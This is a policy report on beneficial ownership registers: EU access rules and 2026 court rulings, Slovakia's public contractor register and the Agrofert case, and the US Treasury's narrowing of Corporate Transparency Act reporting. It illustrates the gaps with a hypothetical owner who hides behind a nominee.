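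Article 12 of the European Union's 2024 directive, *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest*, gives access to anyone who can show an interest in fighting money laundering, the crimes that produce the money, or terrorist financing. A reporter investigating bribery therefore qualifies. The directive presumes such an interest for, among others, journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on these subjects, and for people who may do business with the company they are looking up.

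According to Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026), these users should see the details that used to be public, as well as past owners, a description of the ownership or control structure, and companies dissolved in the last five years. This is more than the general public could see in many countries before 2022.

Since 10 November 2026, a register must answer an application within 12 working days. Article 13 of the directive allows another 12 if the register receives a sudden rush of requests (European Union 2024). Approval lasts three years, and other member states must accept it as proof of the applicant's occupation. Journalists and campaign groups do not have to show a connection to a particular company.

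How quickly users can trace a company's owners depends largely on how countries apply the directive. Transparency International expects approved journalists, campaigners and academics to search the registers directly, but the directive gives a register seven working days to answer each later request. If a country treated each company as a new request, following a chain of five companies could take seven weeks.

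The directive only partly addresses OCCRP's fear of tracking. Registers must not alert a company when someone looks it up, but they must log each search, and an owner can ask to see the log. The register's reply must not identify a journalist or campaign group. *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) reports that owners in Estonia could still learn that a journalist had checked their records, so Lang would be warned even though the reporter was not named.

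Privacy campaigners dislike the directive for the opposite reason. Privacy First, a Dutch group, argues in a legal brief that the access rules are so broad that they in effect keep the registers public. The presumption in favour of business partners supports this argument to some extent, since almost anyone might plausibly be about to buy something from a company.

### Late and contrary countries

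The Commission opened proceedings against 11 countries over the 2025 deadline, and on 25 September 2026 it sent formal notices to 18 over the 2026 deadline. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what those 18 had done by 25 November. Austria had new rules in force that provided for decisions in 12 working days. Greece had passed a law but not yet opened its access route. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had finished a consultation, and Estonia had changed its plans. Abbott Pugh found no new steps in the remaining 11 of the 18 countries.

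France and Luxembourg both received a formal notice although they already gave some access to people with a legitimate interest, so a notice does not mean that a register is shut. A country can also be late because its register is too open.

Estonia's registrar announced in e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026* that from that date only authorised users would see beneficial owners, and that it would stop publishing them as open data. The Russian-language newspaper Деловые ведомости wrote in *Потенциальная угроза безопасности* (2026) that access was being restricted because so much transparency could sometimes endanger business owners. The change did not take place in July. On 19 November the Estonian cabinet acknowledged that it had missed the deadline, and anyone could still search the register by person or company.

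The Czech government sharply restricted access to its register in December 2025 and in June 2026 had a bill before parliament to give the restriction a firmer legal basis, according to Novinky's *Do evidence skutečných majitelů firem bude možné nahlížet jen v případě oprávněného*. Latvia believed it had found a way in its own legislation to keep beneficial owners public, Деловые ведомости reported in June.

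### Two judgments in 2026

On 21 May 2026 the CJEU confirmed that the legitimate-interest test is lawful. Several Italian trust companies had challenged a duty to disclose the beneficial owners of their "trust mandates". Under such a mandate, a client entrusts property to the company, which manages it for the client or someone else. The companies argued, among other things, that giving outsiders access to information about the owners violated the Charter.

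The CJEU's *Anti-money laundering* (2026) reports that the Court rejected this argument and found that access for people with a legitimate interest pursues an important aim and is proportionate. Italy could also apply the rules for trusts to these mandates, even though the client does not transfer ownership of the property. Chambers of commerce may decide whether to exempt an owner who is in danger, but an owner they refuse must be able to get temporary protection from a court.

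The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, welcomed the ruling but noted that it does not undo the one from 2022. It considered a second decision from the same day more important. In that decision, the Court held that when people under sanctions have put assets into trusts, the assets may still count as theirs if they can use them or influence the trustee's decisions. It also held that a court may infer this from the circumstances, which a registrar with only a form and a passport cannot do. Warning signs include needlessly complex structures, companies set up or renamed shortly before sanctions begin, and personal ties between the people involved.

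The other judgment on access came on 3 September 2026, in a case with the invented name *Jautiva*. Latvia published the details of every shareholder in its public limited companies, however small the holding. For individuals, the details included name, personal identification number, contact address, email address and number of shares. Anyone could download the data in bulk without giving a name. Seventeen minority shareholders complained to Latvia's constitutional court, which asked the CJEU for guidance.

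According to the CJEU's *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all* (2026), Latvia made shareholders' data public to create a transparent business environment, prevent money laundering and similar crimes, and enforce sanctions. The Court thought that publishing minority shareholders' names did not help make business more transparent. It found less intrusive ways to pursue the other two aims. Latvia could limit access to people with a legitimate interest and, for sanctions, publish only the names of shareholders on a sanctions list. EU data-protection law therefore rules out giving everyone unconditional online access to minority shareholders' data.

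The ruling extends the reasoning of the 2022 ruling from beneficial owners to legal owners. But data-protection law protects individuals, so a country should still be able to publish the name of a corporate shareholder, such as Oakhurst Holdings.

### What shareholder lists add

Shareholder data provide the simplest check on a declaration of beneficial ownership. Suppose a company declares that nobody holds 25%. If its shareholder list shows one person with 70%, anyone with both documents can see that the declaration is false. If the list shows five people with 20% each, the figures are consistent with the declaration, but someone still has to check whether the five are independent.

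Small shareholders matter for that second question. Lang could avoid the threshold by dividing her shares among five nominees, each of whom would be a minority shareholder of the kind the Latvian case was about. If all five gave the same email address, or turned out to be her employees, a reader would have good reason to suspect her. But contact details are also among the most intrusive parts of the Latvian data, and most of them belong to people who have simply bought shares.

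Transparency International EU singles out Latvia for combining its company and ownership data, which lets users follow the full chain of ownership and tell apart people with the same name. After *Jautiva*, Latvia could offer data on individual shareholders to people with a legitimate interest. In other member states, the sixth directive guarantees such people a description of the ownership structure, but the description need not name every small shareholder.

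None of this would expose Reed if he held all of Millbrook's shares for Lang. The shareholder list and the ownership register would both name Reed, and the match would make the false entry look more reliable.

### New definitions and checks from July 2027

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, unlike a directive, applies directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. It sets the ownership threshold at 25% *or more*, slightly stricter than the UK's. Control through ownership means more than half the shares or votes. Companies must also look for control by other means, even when they have found a large shareholder.

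The Regulation also covers indirect owners whom multiplication alone or the UK's majority-stake rule alone would miss. Lang counts if she has 60% of Oakhurst and Oakhurst has 40% of Millbrook, because she controls a company with a large enough stake. She also counts if she has 40% of a company that owns all of Millbrook. She can no longer avoid registration just by choosing percentages to suit one method, but she could still avoid it by using five nominees with 20% each.

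Companies will have to report changes within 28 days and check their information at least once a year. A company that finds no beneficial owner must justify that statement and name all its senior managers, whereas the UK requires only a declaration. Foreign companies must register if they buy real estate in the EU, win a public contract or become customers of a bank or other regulated firm there.

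Registers must make sure that entries are adequate, accurate and up to date, and they can demand information from companies and their legal and beneficial owners. According to Wahl (2024), in *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*, they can also inspect a company's premises if they doubt its entry. An inspector who found no staff at Oakhurst, or found Lang giving the orders at Millbrook, would have evidence about status that an identity check cannot provide.

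Few registers have experience verifying entries. Slovakia has a separate register for public contractors with its own checks. Denmark asks beneficial owners for a picture of their passport or identity card, follows automated checks with manual ones in suspicious cases, and can dissolve a company that fails to provide accurate information. Thom Townsend of Open Ownership told OCCRP that manual checks like Denmark's require skilled financial investigators, and that there is generally no money for verifying ownership data. The Commission does not have to issue its recommendations on how to verify entries until July 2028, a year after the duty to verify them begins.

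### Reports from banks, and the duty on nominees

Banks and other regulated firms provide a second check. Article 24 of the European Union's Regulation, *Reporting of discrepancies with information contained in beneficial ownership registers* (2024), gives them 14 calendar days to report any difference between the register and what they know about a customer. They must include their evidence and say who they believe the real owner is.

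This could help a great deal at Millbrook if the bank noticed that the dividends always went on to Lang. But a bank that asks only for the declared owner's passport will receive Reed's, find Reed on the register, and have nothing to report. The Regulation requires banks to consult the register as part of their own checks, and a careless bank may copy the entry, so that its record matches the register without independently confirming it.

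Reporting a wrong entry can also alert the person who controls the company. When a bank concludes that an entry is wrong, it must invite the customer to correct it, and in Millbrook's case Lang controls the customer. The Regulation addresses a similar risk elsewhere. A bank that doubts a declared owner should not go on to check the identity of the senior managers if that would tip off the customer.

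Some discrepancy reports will be about format rather than fraud. The EU is introducing a standard form for ownership data but will not apply it to older entries straight away. Boffa (2026), in *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports*, says that registers may therefore be lenient about discrepancies in those entries. That would spare registers many trivial reports, but an old entry that lists a nominee may also go unnoticed for longer.

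Finally, nominees will have to appear on the registers as nominees. The European Union's *Central beneficial ownership registers* (2024), Article 10 of the sixth directive, requires each register to hold information on the nominee arrangements that the Regulation covers and to record later changes to them. Disclosure is one of FATF's three options for nominees, and it again depends on informal nominees like Reed coming forward.

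Outsiders may not learn of a nominee arrangement even when the nominee complies. The directive's list of details available to people with a legitimate interest does not mention nominee arrangements, so a journalist will see them only if a country includes them in its description of the company's ownership structure.

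## Slovakia's register of public contractors and the Agrofert case

A company that wants more than €100,000 from the Slovak state must usually first hire a lawyer or another approved professional to document who its beneficial owners are. The document is public, the professional shares liability for it, and anyone with evidence of a mistake can ask a court to review the entry. The British checks mostly concern the identity of the people named, but Slovakia's Register of Public Sector Partners is also meant to verify that those people are the beneficial owners.

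### The construction company behind the law

Váhostav-SK, Slovakia's largest construction firm, won several big motorway contracts before nearly going bankrupt in 2015. It owed €104.68 million to hundreds of small and medium-sized firms and at first offered to repay 15% over five years, according to OpenOwnership's *Early impacts of public registers of beneficial ownership* (2020). Transparency International's Slovak branch and the data company Bisnode traced its ownership through shell companies in Cyprus and New Zealand to five people in Costa Rica. Each of the five had a 20% stake in a company in the chain, below the usual 25% threshold for beneficial ownership.

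That November, Slovakia set up its first register of owners for companies bidding for public contracts. Companies submitted sworn statements that nobody verified. *Fighting money laundering must go hand in hand with transparency* (Leontiev and Pala, 2022) calls the penalties insignificant and often unenforceable. The present register replaced it on 1 February 2017. In the same year, Váhostav named the businessman Juraj Široký as its beneficial owner and received a fine for misrepresenting its ownership. The company maintains that he acquired his stake only after 2015.

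### From registration to a court challenge

Suppose Millbrook Ltd agrees to rent its warehouse to a Slovak city for a total of €300,000. Millbrook has to register because the contract involves repeated payments worth more than €250,000. The threshold for one-off payments is €100,000. The duty also covers subsidies, EU funds, purchases of state assets and mining rights. Foreign companies are not exempt, so Vera Lang could not avoid registration by making Oakhurst Holdings the landlord.

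Millbrook must hire a lawyer, notary, auditor, tax adviser or bank based in Slovakia to make the entry. This verifier has to investigate independently. *Analýza transparentnosti vlastníctva a verejného obstarávania v Gruzínsku a na Slovensku* (Kevkhishvili and Ivančík, 2024) states that relying on the client's papers is not enough. The verifier then writes a document that sets out the ownership and management structure and explains how he or she identified the owner. According to CEE Legal Matters, the document for a complicated group can have dozens of attachments, such as minutes of shareholder meetings, audit reports and expert opinions on foreign law. Lawyers cannot claim attorney-client privilege for this work.

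Slovakia uses the EU's definition of a beneficial owner but, like the UK, also covers people who act together. The law assumes people are acting together if, for instance, they are relatives or have similar voting records.

The District Court in Žilina keeps the register, but when a company applies, the court checks only whether the application meets the formal requirements. The verifier must confirm the owners again at the end of every year and whenever the ownership changes or the company signs a new public contract.

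Anyone can challenge an entry by giving the court facts that cast reasonable doubt on it, and the court can also open a case itself. The burden of proof then shifts to the company. The court decides only whether Millbrook has reliably proved that its entry is correct and complete, and does not have to find out who really owns the company. While the state would have to prove in an ordinary prosecution that Tom Reed had a secret agreement with Lang, in Žilina Millbrook would have to produce convincing evidence that Reed owned the company for himself, for example by showing that he had paid for the shares and kept the dividends.

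This is a strong answer to unwritten nominee agreements, though it has a cost for honest companies, which may find it hard to prove that no such agreement exists. The penalties are also much heavier than those for failing to verify an identity in the UK:

| Who is liable | Possible consequences |
| --- | --- |
| The company | A fine equal to its economic benefit, or €10,000 to €1 million if the court cannot work that out; removal from the register and a two-year ban on returning; loss of current public contracts |
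| Its directors | A fine of €10,000 to €100,000 and a ban from running companies |
| The verifier | A fine of up to €100,000, and liability for the directors' fine unless the verifier can prove professional care |

### The register's record

Nearly all companies that should register do so. Leontiev and Pala cite a study of about 15,000 public contracts from 2018 and 2019, worth around €29 billion. Only 40 contracts, worth €15.5 million, lacked an ownership entry, which is about 0.3% of the contracts and 0.05% of their total value. These figures don't measure whether the entries were accurate.

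As evidence that the register is accurate, Leontiev and Pala point out that only about 15 of the beneficial owners named by more than 31,000 registered entities were Cypriot citizens. Hundreds of Cypriot shell companies had instead named the Slovaks behind them. This suggests that the register has largely stopped companies from naming a stranger in an offshore centre as their owner, but a Slovak employee or cousin acting as a nominee would not stand out in the same way.

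The challenge procedure has produced few penalties. *Slovak experience with the Register of Public Sector Partners* (Ivančík, 2020) reports the court's figures up to December 2019. The court had opened 91 cases, 65 of them after outside complaints. It had halted 40 and removed two companies from the register. Eight companies had received fines totalling €540,000, an average of €67,500 each. Some of the halted cases may have rested on weak complaints, so the totals do not measure how many entries were false.

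Ivančík also notes that a company can easily avoid a penalty by correcting a false entry before the case begins, because the court examines the entry as it stood at that point. If a journalist called Lang for comment before complaining to the court, Lang could have a verifier replace Reed's name with hers that week. The public would at least learn who owned Millbrook, but Lang would pay nothing for the years in which the entry was false.

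The quality of the documents depends on the verifiers, whom the companies choose and pay. Ivančík found that verifiers still often relied on sworn statements from the companies, although the 2017 law was supposed to make these insufficient. Kevkhishvili and Ivančík consider weak data analysis the register's most serious shortcoming, because no software flags suspicious entries. OpenOwnership's diagram of Váhostav's April 2020 filing clearly shows Široký's control, but it also includes a regulated nominee shareholder and two unknown people. A filing can therefore pass with part of the ownership chain unexplained. No published figure measures how many undisclosed nominees have got through.

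Courts have also struggled to decide when a verifier is too close to a client. Slovakia's Supreme Court reviewed one case that began with a complaint from Transparency International's Slovak branch (Najvyšší súd SR, 2024). The verifier's managing director and the main owner of the company GS-Servis both indirectly owned shares in a third business. The Žilina court had fined the verifier €20,000, the company €5,433 and the company's two directors €10,000 between them.

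The Supreme Court quashed the fines on 31 January 2024 and sent the case back. It accepted that such a tie can disqualify a verifier, but only if it is close enough to threaten impartiality, for example through economic dependence. Acting as the owner's regular lawyer or tax adviser does not disqualify a verifier. The court also ruled that the fines are criminal in character, so the lower courts must apply the principles of criminal punishment. More than six years after the October 2017 verification, nobody had received a final penalty.

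A verification typically costs €250 to €600. Transparency International's Slovak branch estimated the total cost at more than €10 million a year, assuming 20,000 registered entities. At the same average cost, 30,000 entities would pay about €15 million a year. That is around 0.1% of the yearly value of the contracts in the study, though companies may pass the cost on to the state in their prices. The cost is a greater burden for a small firm with one modest contract.

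### Agrofert and the trusts of 2017

The register's best-known result concerned the Czech prime minister Andrej Babiš, who founded Agrofert, a Czech farming, food and chemicals group, in 1993. By 2020 the group had more than 250 subsidiaries, including two of the largest Czech newspapers. A Czech law on conflicts of interest barred members of the government from controlling news media, and in February 2017 Babiš moved all his Agrofert shares into two trusts, 565 of them (89.97%) into AB private trust I and 63 (10.03%) into AB private trust II. The trusts had been set up two days earlier, according to Transparency International EU.

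Babiš became prime minister that December. The Czech register of beneficial owners was closed to the public, but Agrofert's Slovak business had to appear in the Slovak one. In June 2018 Transparency International's Czech branch found a verification document there, dated 30 June 2017, that named five beneficial owners of Agrofert: Babiš, his wife, a lawyer and two members of Agrofert's board. The law firm that drew up the document represented Agrofert, according to Prague Business Journal.

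Babiš replied that he had transferred Agrofert to the trusts. Agrofert accused Transparency International of deliberately misinterpreting the Slovak term for a beneficial owner and said that Babiš did not control its Slovak companies.

Transparency International Česká republika's *Complaint to the European Commission* based its case against Babiš partly on the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, which counts both the founder and the beneficiaries of a trust as beneficial owners. Babiš was both, so it did not matter whether he gave the trustees orders. The complaint also argued that, as prime minister, he was involved in implementing the EU budget, from which Agrofert received subsidies.

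Transparency International also pointed to his power over the trustees. Babiš could dismiss them if they breached their duties, and he was the only one of the five who could remove all the others. This limited power would be weak evidence of day-to-day control on its own. The terms for ending the arrangement are stronger evidence, because the shares were to return to Babiš when he left office. Any subsidy that made Agrofert more valuable in the meantime would eventually benefit him, and the trustees knew they were looking after the company until he took it back.

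A European Commission audit, leaked in late 2019, similarly found that Babiš directly controlled the two trusts and that Agrofert should not have received €17.6 million in EU subsidies. The Commission confirmed the conflict of interest in 2020, according to Transparency International. The Czech register later listed him as Agrofert's beneficial owner too, VSquare reports.

The Slovak entry gave campaigners an official document, prepared by Agrofert's own lawyers, that contradicted the company's public position. It did not settle the matter by itself, because the Commission still had to examine the trusts. Campaigners could read the entry only because Slovakia made it public, which EU law has not required since the 2022 ruling on public access.

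### A new trust in 2026

Babiš lost power after the 2021 election and became prime minister again in December 2025. Brno Daily reports that the campaign group PastVina used data from the Czech register to argue that he was Agrofert's sole owner while a state agency was ordering diesel and fertiliser from the group. In February 2026 he put the Agrofert shares into another trust, RSVP Trust, and declared the conflict of interest resolved.

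The Czech authorities accepted this, at least for farm subsidies. The state agricultural fund resumed payments to Agrofert at the end of April and paid 204 million crowns for May, according to Agris.cz's *iROZHLAS.cz* (2026). In June the regional development ministry told the Commission that its controls worked and that no applicant with a conflict of interest had received subsidies.

On 8 September the Commission announced that Babiš had a potential conflict of interest, which the new trust did not sufficiently resolve (Májek, *Komise potvrdila možný střet zájmů Babiše*, 2026). It suspended €3.18 million in rural development money and asked the Czech authorities not to claim any spending on the companies concerned since 9 December 2025. Babiš said the Commission's opinion did not interest him. He maintains that he neither owns Agrofert nor benefits from it (Domácí Politika, *Babišův svěřenský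 fond podle Komise střet zájmů neřeší*, 2026).

Novinky's *Brusel odmítl Babišův trust. Agrofert může přijít o půlmiliardu ročně* (2026) estimates that Agrofert may lose about half a billion crowns (roughly €21 million) a year. Novinky's *Babišův trust nestačí ani u zemědělských dotací, potvrdila Komise Novinkám* (2026) reports that in October the Commission repeated that Babiš's trust was insufficient for farm subsidies, and that the Czech fund refused to say what it had done about the conflict.

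### Would hidden owners register if they had more to lose?

Andres Knobel, who leads the Tax Justice Network's work on beneficial ownership, argued in September 2026 that these registers fail mainly because owners have no incentive to appear on them. People tell a land registry the truth about who legally owns a house because the entry protects their property. Beneficial owners gain no such protection, since they can control a company, vote and receive dividends without registering. Those rights depend mostly on the shares. Companies therefore comply only if they want to or fear a penalty.

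Knobel proposes that owners should have to register before they can vote or receive dividends. He would also replace limited liability with liability in proportion to ownership. If Lang owned 60% of a company that failed with €1 million in unpaid debts, she would owe €600,000. Creditors would then need to know who the owners were, which would justify making their names public. Knobel accepts that the idea needs more work to avoid unwanted side effects.

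The Agrofert case supports the argument that verifiers' incentives affect whom they name. The company publicly denied that Babiš controlled it, but its own lawyers had named him on the register it had to join to receive Slovak public money. Verifiers risk a fine and the loss of their client's contracts if they leave out an owner, but little if they name someone unnecessarily. This may be why the lawyers named Babiš, though they may simply have applied the Slovak definition of a beneficial owner as they understood it.

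The incentive works only on companies that want something from the state. According to Leontiev and Pala, these include 89 of Slovakia's 100 most profitable companies. A shell company that only holds a villa can stay off the register, though it still has to declare its owners in the general company register, where no professional verifies them.

Knobel's first proposal, that owners must register before they can vote or receive dividends, would have changed little for Agrofert because Babiš was already on the Slovak register. The threat to Agrofert's income came from a separate rule against subsidies for companies that a minister controls, and eight years after the discovery the two sides were still arguing about how it applied. Even the Commission's suspension may not hurt the company directly. The Czech fund had paid the May subsidies from its own budget before asking for reimbursement,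 so the Czech state would bear the first loss.

Agrofert is also a poor test for hidden owners, because everyone knew who had founded it. If only registered owners could vote and collect dividends, Reed would register, vote as Lang told him and pass her the money. Proportional liability would make him owe Millbrook's unpaid debts, and he would probably want much more than £500 for that risk. But Lang could choose a nominee with no savings, and then Millbrook's creditors would get nothing from him. To collect from Lang, they would have to prove that she was the real owner. Shifting the burden of proof, as Slovakia does, would help them, because Millbrook would have to prove that Reed was not her nominee.

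## The US Corporate Transparency Act and its narrowing in 2025 and 2026

Congress intended the American register to cover tens of millions of ordinary companies, whereas Slovakia's covered tens of thousands of public contractors. Unlike Slovakia's, the American register did not require a lawyer or notary to vouch for entries, and the public could not see its data. Companies began filing in January 2024. The Treasury stopped enforcing the filing requirement against American companies in March 2025 and permanently exempted them in August 2026.

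People in the United States form companies under state law, and most states ask little about ownership. In *Corporate Transparency* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed a 2024 survey of state rules. GAO reported that most states ask a corporation for its directors or officers, but only three states and Washington, D.C., ask for shareholders. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) are called members, and they can run it themselves or hire managers. Thirty states ask for the names of an LLC's managers or members, but Delaware asks for neither.

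The Corporate Transparency Act was supposed to fill this gap with a single federal database. It became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026).

### Who had to report, and whom they had to name

The Act places the duty on a "reporting company", which meant any corporation, LLC or similar entity created by filing a document with a state or tribal office, and any foreign company registered to do business in a state. Many partnerships and trusts fell outside the definition because people can create them without such a filing. In December 2024 GAO advised the Treasury to watch for criminals moving to these structures, as experts think may have happened in the UK after 2016.

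Congress exempted 23 categories of entity from reporting, among them banks, insurers, listed companies and charities. Most already give a regulator some information about who runs them. Another exemption covers large operating companies, defined as those with a US office, more than 20 full-time employees and more than $5 million a year in gross receipts. Shell companies rarely meet these criteria, so exempting companies that do was a sensible way to narrow the search. But it left almost all the paperwork to small businesses, whose trade associations became the Act's main opponents.

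Under the Act, a beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it. Senior officers such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer count as having substantial control. So if five people each own 20% of Millbrook Ltd, an American filing would normally still have to name whoever runs the company, whereas a British filing may truthfully declare no person with significant control.

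The American list mixes owners with hired managers. A report gave each person's full name, date of birth, address and identity document number, but not the size of their stake, so a reader could not tell a 60% shareholder from a salaried finance director.

According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the Act excludes nominees from its definition of a beneficial owner. As in the UK, a correct report on a company that Tom Reed holds for Lang would therefore name Lang but not Reed.

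Companies reported who their owners were, and the Treasury accepted the reports with almost no check on whether they were correct. Anyone who wilfully filed false information risked civil and criminal penalties, but the government would first have had to discover that the information was false.

### A closed database that few agencies searched

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the database, may share reports with:

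- federal agencies that work on national security, intelligence or law enforcement;
- state, local and tribal law enforcement;
- federal agencies acting for foreign investigators, prosecutors or judges;
- financial regulators, and Treasury staff whose duties require access;
- banks and other financial institutions that are checking a customer, if the customer consents.

FinCEN planned to admit these users in five phases between spring 2024 and spring 2025. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), a separate audit of access to the data, by March 2026 it had completed only the first, a pilot with six federal law enforcement agencies. The Postal Inspection Service and the IRS's criminal investigators gave up their access in summer 2025, and the FBI's agreement expired in February 2026 without renewal. The only second-phase user with a completed agreement was a Treasury office. State police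 and banks, in later phases, were still waiting.

The six agencies searched the database more each month from June to September 2024. Searches then fell sharply in October and mostly stayed low until March 2026. FinCEN attributes this to lawsuits, changes to the programme and the Treasury's decision to exempt American companies. These may explain why searches stayed low, but the first nationwide court order came in December 2024 and the exemption in March 2025, both after the drop. The database was also far from complete that autumn. Companies that existed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file, so an agent who looked one up in October might well have found nothing.

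FinCEN expected about 32.5 million companies to report. In March 2026 it held about 16.4 million reports, about half as many. Some companies may have filed more than once, for example to correct a mistake, so the share that complied could be lower than half. Courts suspended the main deadline four weeks beforehand, so the total also does not show how many companies would have filed under steady enforcement.

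FinCEN monitored the people who searched the database more closely than the companies that filed reports. According to GAO, staff reviewed search logs each month, sampling queries for weak justifications or excessive use, and found no problems. GAO describes no comparable sampling of the companies' reports.

### Courts suspended the duty, but the Treasury ended it

Small businesses and their associations challenged the Act, arguing mainly that Congress cannot use its power over interstate commerce to regulate a company merely because it exists under state law, and that compulsory disclosure is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. A federal court in Alabama accepted the first argument.

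Two judges in Texas then halted the scheme. On 3 December 2024 the judge in *Texas Top Cop Shop* blocked enforcement across the country, and on 7 January 2025 another judge, in *Smith*, suspended the reporting rule. The Supreme Court lifted the first order on 23 January, but companies still did not have to file because the second remained in force. On 18 February the *Smith* judge suspended the second order, and FinCEN announced that companies had to file again.

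The reporting requirement had been back in force for 12 days when the Treasury announced, on 2 March 2025, that it would not enforce penalties against US citizens or American companies. No court order was blocking enforcement at the time.

On 26 March 2025, an interim rule removed American companies from the definition of a reporting company and let foreign companies leave out of their reports any owner who was a "US person". FinCEN planned to finalise the rule by the end of that year, but a government shutdown and other delays prevented this.

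In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit rejected the constitutional challenge to the Act, reversing the Alabama decision. It held that the Act, on its face, falls within Congress's commerce power and does not violate the Fourth Amendment. *What Happened to FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act?* (Titens, 2026) reports that three other appeals courts had paused their cases to wait for the final rule, and that more than 90 trade associations urged the government to support a Supreme Court hearing. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The refusal leaves the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place without deciding whether the Act is constitutional.

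By then the ruling affected very few companies. FinCEN's final rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), took effect on 14 August. It makes the interim exemptions permanent and adds some smaller ones. For instance, a foreign company no longer has to name the American who filed its registration papers.

FinCEN estimates that about 20,000 companies remain covered, or 0.06% of the original 32.5 million. GAO also gives a figure of about 124,000. The lower figure counts companies that FinCEN expected to comply in the first year, which may account for part of the difference. By either figure, the rule exempts more than 99% of the companies that once had to report.

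Some members of Congress want to put the exemption into the statute, where a later Treasury Secretary could not reverse it. A House committee narrowly approved such a bill in April 2026, and two senators introduced a similar one that month.

### One foreign owner, four ways to do business in Delaware

Suppose Lang is neither a US citizen nor a US resident and wants a company that can trade in Delaware. What she must disclose to FinCEN depends on whose company law she uses:

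| What Lang does | Report to FinCEN | Does it name Lang? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forms Larkspur LLC in Delaware and owns all of it | None | No |
| Registers Oakhurst Holdings, her foreign company, to do business in Delaware | Within 30 days | Yes |
| Has Oakhurst own Larkspur, without registering Oakhurst in any state | None | No |
| Registers Oakhurst and passes off an American nominee as its only owner | Within 30 days | No |

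The first two rows have the same owner, business and state. Lang avoids the report by creating a new company in Delaware instead of registering an existing one there. GAO notes that foreigners can generally form an American company the same way residents do, with no restriction on foreign ownership.

The report in the fourth row is false, because a nominee is not a beneficial owner, but it would be hard to spot. A foreign company whose owners are all American must still file details about itself but not about its owners, so Oakhurst's report would not even give an investigator the nominee's name to follow up.

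Delaware's own rules would require a little information about Larkspur. An LLC's registered agent, the local firm that accepts legal documents for it, must keep a contact person on file. Since 2019 the agent has also had to take steps to verify the identity of the customer who forms the company. If Lang sent Reed to place the order, the agent could verify Reed's identity rather than Lang's.

According to Weber and Issar (2026), in *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*, commenters warned FinCEN that foreigners could avoid reporting by forming an American company. FinCEN left the rule unchanged and pointed to banks' customer checks and existing police powers.

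The exemption for foreign-owned American companies is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's own account of the danger. In its 2026 assessment of money-laundering risks, the Treasury emphasised foreign shell companies and presented the interim rule as an answer to them. If foreign owners are the main worry, the Treasury could have exempted American owners and kept the reporting duty for foreign-owned American companies. Most small businesses would then not have had to name anyone, though each would still have had to check whether it had a foreign owner. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a research institute focused on national security, objected that the narrowed register omits "the very entities" that criminals most often exploit.

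### Deleting the reports already filed

FinCEN also plans to delete most of the information it has collected. Under the final rule, it will remove information about American companies and about anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because a report cites a US passport or driving licence. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of deletions, after which FinCEN will make no more. Information about US persons in filings made after 10 February 2027 will stay in the database.

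Nobody has to request deletion, and FinCEN will not confirm individual deletions. The agency will post a notice when it has finished, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026).

Only about 15,000 of the 16.4 million reports came from foreign companies, so the sweep could delete more than 99.9% of the database. It could also delete data on foreigners who own American companies. If Lang had formed Larkspur in 2024 and truthfully reported herself, for example, her details would be in an American company's report. In Congress, the Senate version of the bill orders the deletion of data on US persons only, while the House version also covers companies that no longer have to report.

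Supporters of deletion say that data the government has no reason to hold can only leak or be misused, which is a reasonable concern when the data includes millions of home addresses and passport numbers. But old entries can help investigators years later, as one did in the Zedcex case. A register that companies once had to complete also names owners who had no reason to hide at the time.

On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules and preserve the data. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that the states consider the deletion a breach of federal record-keeping requirements and want the court to halt it while the case proceeds. It was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting data. The Act requires FinCEN to keep ownership records for at least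 five years after a company ceases to exist. That period has not started for millions of the reports, because the companies they cover still exist.

For now, the lawsuit doesn't change anyone's duties. If the states win, American companies may once more be required to report, and those that filed in 2024 may have to file again.

### The Treasury's reasons and the replies to them

In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the final rule "a victory for common sense" and said it would not compromise national security. The department argues that most small companies are legitimate, so nearly all the effort of reporting falls on people who have done nothing wrong, and that the reports are not useful enough to justify that effort. It also argues that foreign companies pose a higher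 risk, and that other measures, above all banks' checks on their customers, can deal with much of the remaining risk.

Opponents of the Act also objected on privacy grounds. Small-business groups worried about the security of the database, and Senator Mike Lee, a sponsor of the Senate bill, called the reporting rules "burdensome and intrusive". Since the public never had access, they were objecting to the government holding the information at all. This objection goes further than the EU court's 2022 ruling, which was against public access and did not affect the authorities' access.

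Groups representing police and prosecutors disagree with the Treasury about how useful the reporting requirement is. The National District Attorneys Association warned that the exemption would weaken prosecutors' ability to fight criminal enterprises that use shell companies, and a coalition of narcotics officers said that drug traffickers hide their proceeds in such companies. The Treasury's own 2024 risk assessment had called the lack of timely ownership information the most significant and longstanding gap in its defences against money laundering.

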